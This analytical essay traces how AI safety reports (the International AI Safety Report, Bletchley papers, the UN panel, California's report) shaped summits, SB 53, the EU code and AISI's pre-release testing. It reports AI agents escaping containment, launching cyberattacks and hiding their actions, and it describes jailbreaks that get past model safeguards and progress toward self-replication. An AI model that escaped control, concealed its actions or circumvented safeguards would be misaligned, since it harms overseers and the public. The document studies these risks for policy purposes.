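In July, Andrew Strait, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Other critics suspected that companies liked the term for that reason. The British definition partly answers this objection because it includes models that match today's best, so it covered GPT-4 in 2023. But much of the harm that worried the critics came from older and simpler systems that employers, lenders and public agencies were using to make decisions about people, and the definition still leaves those out.

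The organisers replied in their introduction that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation. They thought that existing work at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and elsewhere dealt with these better, and that the summit should not duplicate it. They also gave one of the eight roundtables to the effects of frontier AI on society. Its participants, led by the Dutch technology policy expert Marietje Schaake, applied the language of the frontier debate to AI already in use, describing its risks in their summary as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

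The Chair's summary describes work on frontier risks as "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms. Governments can do both, but a two-day summit has less room for both, because time spent on loss of control is not available for topics such as biased hiring software. The organisers deliberately narrowed the discussion at Bletchley. There is some reason to doubt that this took attention or money away from present harms elsewhere, since the Declaration's signatories also affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing fairness, privacy and bias.

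*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, judged that the summit had brought long-term risks to the forefront of the AI safety debate and made a substantive contribution to global governance. If that is right, the summit did more than the papers to set the agenda. The papers were closer to the critics' position than the summit was. The discussion paper puts societal harms first among its three headings, and the Government Office for Science argued that measures against today's risks were good preparation for some future ones. It called a focus on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "inefficient".

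### Use of the scenarios after 2023

The scenarios stayed in use after the summit. In its 2026 update, the Government Office for Science reported that departments across government had used them to test policies and that demand for them remained regular. A department might, for example, check whether its plan for retraining workers would still make sense in the scenario where AI automates whole sectors by 2030.

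The office's general statement could describe either instrumental or conceptual use, and the office is describing its own work. Still, the claim is plausible, because scenarios without government interventions suit this purpose and the office chose to produce a second set.

The office worked on that second set with the AI Security Institute, whose creation Sunak had announced alongside the original papers. It kept its method and most of its uncertainties, but separated job losses from how much people use AI. It also used firmer language about extreme risk. In 2023 it had found insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat, whereas in 2026 it wrote that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" unless governments intervened.

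Part of the first set of scenarios had also become outdated. In the 2023 scenario where AI disappoints, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with tasks that take several steps and usually need close human supervision. By June 2026 the office was reporting that AI systems already worked with high autonomy and surpassed experts in some fields. Officials who had tested a policy against that scenario in 2024 would have needed to test it again within two years.

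## Building a shared understanding: the International AI Safety Report

The British government wrote the Bletchley papers for one meeting, but the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of that meeting, appears regularly. If it succeeds, officials in many countries will think about AI risks in similar terms even if they respond differently, which would be conceptual use on an international scale.

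This kind of influence can't be traced to a single decision. Suppose the health ministers of 30 countries read the same report on AI-assisted hacking. Two years later, ten have bought better network security, five have trained hospital staff and the rest have done nothing, but all 30 now assume that a novice could use AI to hack a hospital. The report may have convinced them, or they may have learned it from news of real attacks.

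One partial solution is to look at what governments sign together. Diplomats argue over the wording of summit declarations, so a finding from the report has to get past people with reasons to remove it. But every signatory must accept the text, so one reluctant host can keep out an idea that most of the others share. A report's absence from a declaration is therefore weaker evidence than its presence.

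### How the report works

Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. More than 30 people write it, mostly from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international bodies. The second report lists panel nominees from 29 countries, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not on the list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the companies that reviewed the draft.

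The writers decide which comments to accept, so neither a government nor a company can veto a finding. The report is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the IPCC's member governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. The British government still has a large role in the report. AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and the British Crown owns the second report.

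The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Where the evidence is unclear, it describes the range of outcomes the evidence allows. For example, it describes three plausible paths for AI progress before 2030: a slowdown, continued progress at the recent pace, or dramatic acceleration if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or supporting government. This allows experts who reject a finding to stay on the panel and governments to support the report without accepting anything in it.

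The second report's central idea is the "evidence dilemma": AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The phrase is unusual enough to be worth looking for in other documents.

| Edition | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts; written in time for the Seoul summit |
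| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 96 experts; also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 experts; limited to risks from the most capable systems, with more scenarios and forecasts |

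### Seoul: a promise to use the report

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* appeared shortly before the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024. Bengio, McDermid and colleagues (2024) had full discretion over its content, as later teams did over theirs.

The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the summit's three texts. In them, the leaders of ten countries, including France and the United States, and the EU affirmed that they intended to use assessments such as the report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU noted the interim report and looked forward to the full one, due before the following summit in France.

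These references show that governments knew of the report and wanted to be seen supporting it. But they are promises to use it later, and the phrase "where appropriate" let each government decide when to do so.

The ministers also said that AI could pose severe risks by helping people make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. The interim report covered both risks, but so had the Bletchley papers. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 16 companies had agreed the day before to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which leading developers would publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. The interim report therefore probably gave scientific support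 to categories that diplomats and companies were already using.

### Paris: a statement without the report

Bengio's team published the first full report 12 days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) said the report would inform the discussions there.

By then the summit statement was almost finished. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reproduces a draft dated 30 January, one day after the report came out. Apart from minor formatting changes, the draft matches the final text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that EU member states had approved the statement by the evening of 6 February.

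Lack of time does not fully explain why the report is missing from the statement. Governments' nominees advised on the report while it was being written, and France had signed both Seoul texts in which the signatories looked forward to using it. The organisers could have left room for its findings in the statement if they had wanted to include them.

The word "risks" appears once in the final text, in a sentence about information integrity. The text does not cover weapons, loss of control, or the thresholds that ministers had promised to work on. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and reaffirmed their commitment to a planned UN scientific panel on AI, but did not mention the scientific report that had just come out. The statement shares some subjects with the first full report, such as AI's effect on the environment, but these were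 common topics that the organisers could have taken from almost any source.

The hosts' attitude is the more likely explanation. According to Transformer, Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British security think tank, describes banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says that discussion of the new report took place in "a back room" and that companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

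Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the statement, but the UK and the US refused. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Vice-President JD Vance told the summit to put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety, so the American refusal is unlikely to have been a protest at the neglect of safety.

The British case is less clear. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance", TVC News reported. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, the philosopher John Tasioulas attributed the decision not to sign to Britain's alignment with the US and its preference for a less precautionary approach than the EU's. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at AISI, told Transformer before the summit that Britain should strongly consider not signing if the US declined to. None of these explanations depends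 on the report.

The report did give critics something to cite. In the Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, the physicist and safety campaigner Max Tegmark argues that leaders should at least have addressed the security concerns the report raised. Tegmark already wanted stronger action, so he was using the report as ammunition, in Weiss's sense. The report very probably had no effect on the Paris statement. It could have changed what some officials believed, but there was no sign of this at the summit.

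### Delhi: a foreword and a declaration

India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, knew about the second report, because he wrote one of its forewords. In it, he drew attention to model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a given capability. He also wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety was closely tied to inclusion.

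The report came out on 3 February 2026. A week later, EU governments received the revised text of the declaration for India's AI Impact Summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces this text, which is almost identical to the declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published after the summit.

The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the final declaration. Its passage on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. The Indian government left evaluations, thresholds and if-then commitments out of the declaration, although it praised them in another document the same month.

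A foreword needs only one minister's approval, whereas 90 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, eventually endorsed the declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the summit also produced voluntary commitments on frontier AI, which the Indian government announced separately and Fortune counted as safety commitments.

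| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that endorsed the texts | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers) | 58 | 90 |
| *International AI Safety Report* mentioned | Yes | No | No |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Yes | No | No |
| AI that escapes human control | Yes | No | No |
| Information integrity | No | Yes | No |
| Jobs | Reskilling | Effects on work, with new observatories | Reskilling |

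The summit texts covered severe risks less as the evidence for those risks grew. In the second report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If the report had been the main influence on the summits, the texts should have covered severe risks more. A larger group of signatories, new hosts and a new American government explain the change much better.

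### The United Nations panel

The report's influence is most visible in the work of another scientific body. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July 2026, shares several people, a method and a central idea with the *International AI Safety Report*. These overlaps need separate treatment because some of them came from other sources.

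The panel came from UN diplomacy. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states committed to creating it, and the General Assembly established it the following year. The first full Safety Report came out four months after that commitment. The interim report was already out and may have shown that such a review was feasible, but a UN advisory body on AI had also been working on its own report, which the leaders in Seoul said they looked forward to reading.

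Diplomats determined much of the panel's composition and scope too. The General Assembly appointed 40 experts, balanced by gender and drawn from all five UN regional groups, and excluded military AI from their remit. The panel gave children's rights, economic development and the languages that AI serves badly much more space than Bengio's second report did. In one of its examples, translation software rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides", so speakers of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, were told that they had received insecticides intravenously.

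At least four of the panel's 40 members also worked on the Safety Reports. The panel elected one of them, Bengio, as co-chair alongside the journalist Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the second report, and Hoda Heidari co-authored the interim report with Bengio.

The two groups' similar methods are weaker evidence that one borrowed from the other. Both review existing research and avoid prescribing policy, but the IPCC had worked this way for decades, so each could have copied the IPCC. The UN panel also worked differently in some ways. Its members wrote the report themselves, in about three months and more than 60 online meetings, and left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards.

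Counting references is a misleading way to judge how much the panel's findings drew on Bengio's series. Only three of the 386 entries in the panel's bibliography are to the series, and two of those are to the same report. But the panel cites that report in at least six places, including for the "evidence dilemma", which it put in its executive summary and made the main point of its governance chapter. For many other findings that the two reports share, such as that AI models can often recognise a test, the panel cites the original research, so it may not have needed the Safety Report for them.

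The phrase is good evidence of conceptual influence, but that influence could have come from the report or from Bengio, who led both groups and may have brought the idea with him. Either way, a panel with members from China, Russia and the United States accepted the phrase as a description of the problem governments face.

The idea also lost part of its meaning by the time it reached the UN. Bengio and colleagues consider both acting too early and waiting too long dangerous. The UN panel's executive summary mentions only that evidence may come too late, although a later chapter acknowledges that acting now means acting on insufficient science. In a United Nations press release, Secretary-General António Guterres warned about the danger of waiting. The sentence about existential risk had similarly lost part of its meaning at Bletchley.

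A diplomatic decision also changed the content of the scientific report. Bengio's team narrowed the second Safety Report to emerging risks, partly to complement the UN panel, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

### Geneva and the Security Council

Delegates to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, had five days to read the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI before the scheduled opening on 6 July. The panel's launch page offered the full text only in English and French, with an executive summary in the UN's other four official languages. Delegations could use the summary as a briefing, but governments would have struggled to change their positions in so little time. The panel's next annual report, due before the second dialogue in New York in May 2027, should be a fairer test of its influence on policy.

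On 23 September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that, by his account, AI agents from leading companies had recently escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to hide what they had done (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He called for governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance, and for developers to report security incidents and show independent experts that a system is safe before training or releasing it.

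Both of his reports avoid recommendations like these. He mentioned neither report in the speech and based his case on the recent incidents. The speech shows that the chair of a scientific review can get a hearing at the world's main security body, but it is weak evidence that the review's findings had persuaded anyone there. Bengio welcomed statements made that week by Guterres and national leaders who wanted controls on frontier AI. The incidents are a more likely cause of those statements than a report from February or July. This fits the expectation that scanning has more influence when an event makes its subject urgent.

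His advocacy makes the science more "salient", in Cash and colleagues' terms, to the Security Council, but governments that oppose licensing may now find it harder to regard his reports as neutral.

### National governments

Several governments have helped their officials find the report. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2026) presents the second edition on an official website and names the Australian who sat on the advisory panel. Chinese officials can also learn of the findings in several ways. China nominated a panel member, two senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the state-owned newspaper China Daily (2026) covered the UN panel's report within two days. All this is evidence that officials have access to the findings, but to show that they used them, one would need a Chinese rule or an Australian policy that contains something distinctive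 from the report.

Legislation is a stricter test of the report's influence than summits, because a law needs definitions and thresholds, which researchers can compare with earlier texts. A mention in a parliamentary debate is much weaker evidence. Counting such mentions would measure how well politicians know the report, but it would have the same weakness as counting references in the UN panel's bibliography. In the panel's case, one borrowed phrase mattered more than the number of references.

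### Would recommendations have helped?

The rule against recommendations probably made it easier to assemble such a broad panel. Governments that disagree about whether to regulate AI could all nominate an expert, because doing so committed them to nothing. Companies could review drafts without seeming to endorse new rules for themselves. If the report had called for licensing, as Bengio later did in New York, some of these governments and companies would probably have stayed away. But the rule did not guarantee support, since the United States was missing from the second report's panel even though the rule still applied.

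The same rule made the report easy to ignore. A government that rejects a recommendation may have to explain why, but France and India could support the report and leave its findings out of their summit texts without having to explain the omission.

Recommendations from scientists would probably not have changed this, since governments dropped even a specific promise of their own. In Seoul, ministers had promised to work on risk thresholds and aim for proposals before Paris, but the Paris statement omitted the thresholds.

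The promise did make the omission easier to see. Transformer could quote the words ministers had agreed to and point out that nothing had come of them, while Tegmark could complain only that leaders had not addressed the report's concerns. Recommendations might have exposed governments' neglect in the same way without preventing it, and the report could have lost the support of some of the countries that gave it its standing.

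## Supplying the content of laws: California and the European Union

A scanning product supplies the content of a law when a category, threshold or duty in the law comes from the product. In the health minister's case, the borrowed content was the eleven-hour interval between copies. Such a match is usually stronger evidence than a citation because it is less likely to happen by accident. Suppose half of orders based on the testers' report would use an eleven-hour interval, but only one in 100 orders written without it would. Finding the interval then multiplies the odds that the order borrowed from the report by 50, which raises a probability of 50% to 98%.

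The match is much weaker evidence if the report and the order could both have taken the figure from another source. If a security standard already recommended eleven hours, perhaps 40 in 100 orders written without the report would also contain that figure. The match then raises the estimate from 50% to only 56%. Laws on frontier AI often have such common sources, because company policies, earlier bills and summit declarations cover the same risks.

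### From a veto to an expert report

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the largest AI models. It covered models trained with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the rules.

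Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" but objected that the bill ignored smaller models and lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked three experts to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group was therefore advising a governor who had already said he wanted rules of some kind.

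The group released a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and published its final text on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) built "directly" on the first full *International AI Safety Report* to describe the technology. It adopted the international report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and its distinction between harms with established evidence, such as scams and bias, and those with growing evidence, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

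Other government scanning played a smaller part. The California report suggested that pre-deployment testing by the American and British institutes might help show which risk evaluations to trust. But it relied largely on AI companies for the newest evidence. OpenAI, for example, had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

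They also took the "evidence dilemma" from the Safety Report and drew a policy conclusion from it. If governments have too little evidence to choose strict rules, they can first require companies to produce more of it. Bengio's team could not have proposed this, because their report makes no recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues did not argue for or against any bill either, but they offered legislators eight principles:

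1. Target interventions, and balance benefits against material risks.
2. Use many kinds of evidence, including simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harms.
3. Make early design choices carefully, because they are hard to reverse.
4. Align companies' incentives with safety.
5. Require more transparency, on the principle of "trust but verify".
6. Protect whistleblowers, support third-party evaluation and publish information.
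7. Set up a system for reporting harmful incidents.
8. Fit thresholds to a law's purpose, and keep them easy to change.

### What reached the statute

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, before the draft report came out. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. In early July, its title still referred only to whistleblowers, foundation models and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. SB 1047 had included both CalCompute and whistleblower protections, so neither idea came from the working group.

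On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener announced amendments that would make the bill much broader, requiring companies to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents (Bloomberg Government, *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies*, 2025). The advocacy group Encode AI (2025), a sponsor of the bill, said the same day that the amendments would codify the working group's recommendations. Comparing the bill's versions from before and after June therefore helps to separate the report's possible effects from Wiener's earlier plans.

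The clearest borrowing is in the legislature's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). One finding repeats 24 consecutive words from the fourth principle. Another copies most of the sixth but omits third-party evaluation. The omission fits the final law, which does not require independent audits.

Another finding warns of "malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Wiener quoted nearly the same list from the California Report in his statement for an earlier analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The California Report had used that list to summarise the international Safety Report. The Safety Report therefore very probably influenced the statute through the California Report, though only in a passage that imposes no duties.

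The law's review clause is stronger evidence of practical influence. Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to judge a threshold by how early a developer can tell that it applies, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider the same three points, in the same order, when it recommends changes to the law's definitions each year. Wiener's staff could have found these ideas in the earlier research on thresholds that the report cited. But the three points were in the bill within weeks of the final report, so the staff very likely borrowed them from it.

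The incident system is also fairly close to what the working group had favoured, which was compulsory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, and any member of the public may also report one.

The origin of the law's central duty is harder to trace. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. SB 1047 would also have required safety protocols, and leading developers had promised at the Seoul summit to publish such frameworks. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

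New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which, like California's SB 53, requires safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Legislators there were already considering such a bill when California's working group finished its report, so a state can evidently adopt these requirements without commissioning a report. The Assembly committee's analysis identified two of the working group's recommendations that were in SB 53 but not in New York's bill: a transparency report for each new model and an internal channel for employees' concerns. The working group's report is more likely to have influenced these two provisions, although several companies already published documents like the transparency reports.

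### Where legislators ignored the advice

The law's computing threshold did not come from the report. Wiener told legislators that 10²⁶ operations was "consistent with what we did with SB 1047", according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The working group had advised against a threshold based on computing power alone. It also advised against general thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models.

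SB 53 uses computing power to decide which developers it covers and revenue to decide which of them have the heavier duties. Business groups quoted the working group's warning about company size in their letter against the bill, so both supporters and opponents were using the report to argue their case.

In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly independent audits, starting in 2030, to the bill, explicitly to implement the working group's advice on third-party assessment. By September, legislators had removed the audits, taken contractors out of the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Adam Billen of Encode AI told the September hearing that the last amendments brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations, but removing the audits moved it further from them.

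### Why Newsom signed

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. His office said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "builds on recommendations" from the report. Wiener had already told legislators that he had incorporated "aspects" of the report. The working group's leaders said, with more restraint, that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

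Wiener and Newsom both had reasons to emphasise the bill's connection to the report. Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last bill, and Newsom could sign a second one more easily if it followed advice he had commissioned. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, published by Wiener's office, says that the bill draws on the report and also "codifies" companies' voluntary commitments. Both can be true, because the working group had itself studied what companies were doing.

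The report may have done more to get SB 53 signed than to shape its content. But Newsom might have signed the bill without any report, because it was much weaker than SB 1047, with no board, no audits and no ban on releasing dangerous models, and Wiener had negotiated its final form with Newsom's administration. The report very likely supplied some of the law's text and its review criteria, and it is fairly likely to have influenced the incident system. It is uncertain whether California would have had such a law in 2025 without the report.

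The committee staff's July analysis also shows a sign of conceptual use. It opens with the Safety Report's account of the evidence dilemma and says that Newsom emphasised this dilemma in his veto. Newsom's message did not use the phrase, and the first full Safety Report appeared four months later, so the staff were using an idea from the report to make sense of an older dispute.

### The European code of practice

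The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains one way to fulfil the duties.

Companies that sign the code agree to write a safety framework, define levels of risk, test their models, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. In effect, compliance includes a small amount of horizon scanning.

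ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies must consider broad types of risk, such as risks to public health and fundamental rights, and then pay particular attention to four specific risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first full Safety Report covered similar risks.

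| Risk specified in the code | Closest category in the January 2025 Safety Report |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biological and chemical attacks, under malicious use |
| Loss of control | Loss of control, under malfunctions |
| Cyber offence | Cyberattacks, under malicious use |
| Harmful manipulation | Manipulation of public opinion, under malicious use |

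The code's list of risks looks close to the Safety Report's, but the drafters had other likely sources and could have written the same list without the report. The AI Act's preamble had already named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control and disinformation. OpenAI and Anthropic also grouped the four kinds of weapons together in their safety tests, as the code does.

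The Safety Report and the AI Act use the word "systemic" differently. The Safety Report applies it to risks from widespread use of AI, including job losses and dependence on a few companies, while the Act applies it mainly to dangers specific to models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced. That phrase resembles the British definition of frontier AI written for Bletchley in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act. The resemblance is weak evidence of a link, because the phrase is only three words long and the industry's definition was similar.

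### Influence through documents and through people

The evidence that the same people worked on both the code and the Safety Report is much stronger. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) names Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald as the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter, with six vice-chairs. One vice-chair, Daniel Privitera, was also a leading writer of the Safety Report. A talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, identifies another vice-chair as a co-founder of the UK's AISI and a third as an early member. Schaake had led the Bletchley roundtable on AI's effects on society.

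The California Report has similar connections. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had helped write the first full Safety Report. Bengio reviewed the Californian draft, as did Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair for the European code. Anka Reuel, another vice-chair, belonged to the Californian writing group. Similarities between the Californian and European rules are therefore poor evidence that two governments independently reached the same conclusions.

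Suppose one of the government testers leaves the laboratory, joins the health ministry and drafts the order on offline copies. The order includes the eleven-hour interval, but nobody at the ministry needed to open the report, so the testing has influenced policy through a person. The influence would have come through a document if an official who had never met the testers had taken the figure from their report.

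There is good evidence that a report influenced California's statute. Legislative staff who had not written the report quoted it with page numbers, and sentences from it ended up in the statute. In Brussels, experts who already knew the material wrote the code themselves, so any borrowed idea could have come from their own knowledge as easily as from a document.

The dates also complicate the European case. The Commission appointed the chairs nine months before it published the code, so in about October 2024, before the first full Safety Report came out. The full report therefore cannot have earned Bengio the position, although the interim report may have helped. He then worked on both texts at once, so ideas could have moved in either direction. The chairs also could not simply write down their own views, because they had to work within the Act and revise several drafts in response to companies,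 civil society groups and other experts.

The difference affects how a government should spend money on scanning. If influence comes mostly through documents, the government should fund clear text that is ready when legislators need it. If influence comes mostly through people, training experts and lending them to other institutions may achieve more than another publication.

| Provision | Possible source | Rival source | Evidence that the possible source mattered |
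|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: opening findings | California Report | None likely for the wording | Very strong, but the findings impose no duties |
| SB 53: criteria for reviewing definitions | California Report | Earlier research on thresholds | Strong |
| SB 53: incident reports from developers and the public | California Report | New York's bill; systems in other industries | Moderate |
| SB 53: published safety frameworks | California Report | SB 1047; New York's bill; company practice | Weak |
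| SB 53: threshold of 10²⁶ operations | California Report | SB 1047 | None; the report advised against relying on computing power alone |
| EU code: four specified risks | *International AI Safety Report* | AI Act's preamble; company practice | Weak for the document, moderate for its authors |
| EU code: safety frameworks | *International AI Safety Report* | Seoul commitments; company practice | Weak |

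### Current legal position

SB 53 binds companies that do business in California. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, and the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing summaries of reported incidents from that date.

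The European code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must find another way to meet the AI Act duties it covers. As adopted, the Act applied those duties from August 2025 and allowed the Commission to enforce them a year later. Companies send their European safety frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, whereas California requires them to publish less detailed versions.

The code's chairs and vice-chairs doubted that the AI Office could keep up with the technology. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, though they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They asked the office to set up a foresight unit, because it was "nobody's job" there to follow frontier AI and work out what it meant for enforcement.

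## Changing products rather than policy: the routine work of the AI Security Institute

Government testers can reduce a risk without a change in the law. In the health minister's case, they could show the developer how its model helped a novice break into a hospital network. The developer could then train the model to refuse such requests and release only the repaired version. Hospitals would be safer without any action by the minister, who might never hear about the change.

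This would still be instrumental use, even though a company made the decision. AISI describes such work with developers as a key part of what it does. Its influence is harder for outsiders to assess than influence on a law, because companies rarely publish each version of their safeguards, as legislatures do with bills.

### How a finding becomes a fix

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add software that monitors conversations and blocks harmful answers. A jailbreak is a way round these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests. AISI's staff pose as attackers, look for jailbreaks and report them to the developer. If the testers start early enough, the developer can fix the problem before release.

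How much government researchers can examine depends on the company. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given them versions of its systems from several stages of development, configurations unavailable to the public, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic changed its defences partly in response to their findings.

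Some safeguards have become much stronger. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether two leading systems, released six months apart, could be made to help with biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. AISI attributed this kind of progress to extra layers of defence and to companies' greater efforts to find and fix jailbreaks, so its own reports can explain only part of it. The first developer could have found the public jailbreak without a government tester. AISI is more likely to have made a difference with the new jailbreak, which the second developer had apparently missed.

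Even the improved safeguards failed against experts. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and often found safeguards easier to bypass for harmful requests outside biology. Fixes therefore make misuse slower and harder but don't prevent it.

A developer also cannot fix a model that people have already downloaded, because they can remove the safeguards from their own copies. In a newer comparison, the AI Security Institute found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Even a perfect fix to a closed model would therefore probably keep its hacking abilities from criminals for only about half a year. The health minister would still need to order hospitals to make offline copies of their records, though the fix would give them time to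 do it.

### What AISI produces and who sees it

| Output | Who sees or uses it | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Findings from tests of unreleased models | The developer and government officials | Safeguards and release decisions |
| Briefings and exercises | National security bodies and other departments | Plans for emergencies |
| Inspect and other free testing software | Governments, companies and researchers | How other people test models |
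| Research papers and evaluations of single models | Anyone | Understanding of a particular risk |
| *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Anyone | Understanding of the overall direction |

The trends report gave the public an overview of two years of mostly private testing on more than 30 systems, and made no policy recommendations. It covered models released up to October 2025, so its figures are now out of date.

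| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards an AI copying itself | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% for two models |
| Open-ended biology questions | Below PhD-level experts in 2022 | Up to 60% above them |

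Experts scored 38% on these deliberately difficult biology questions, so a score 60% higher is still only about 61%. Models had a larger lead over experts in solving problems that arise during laboratory work, where the best scored almost 90% higher.

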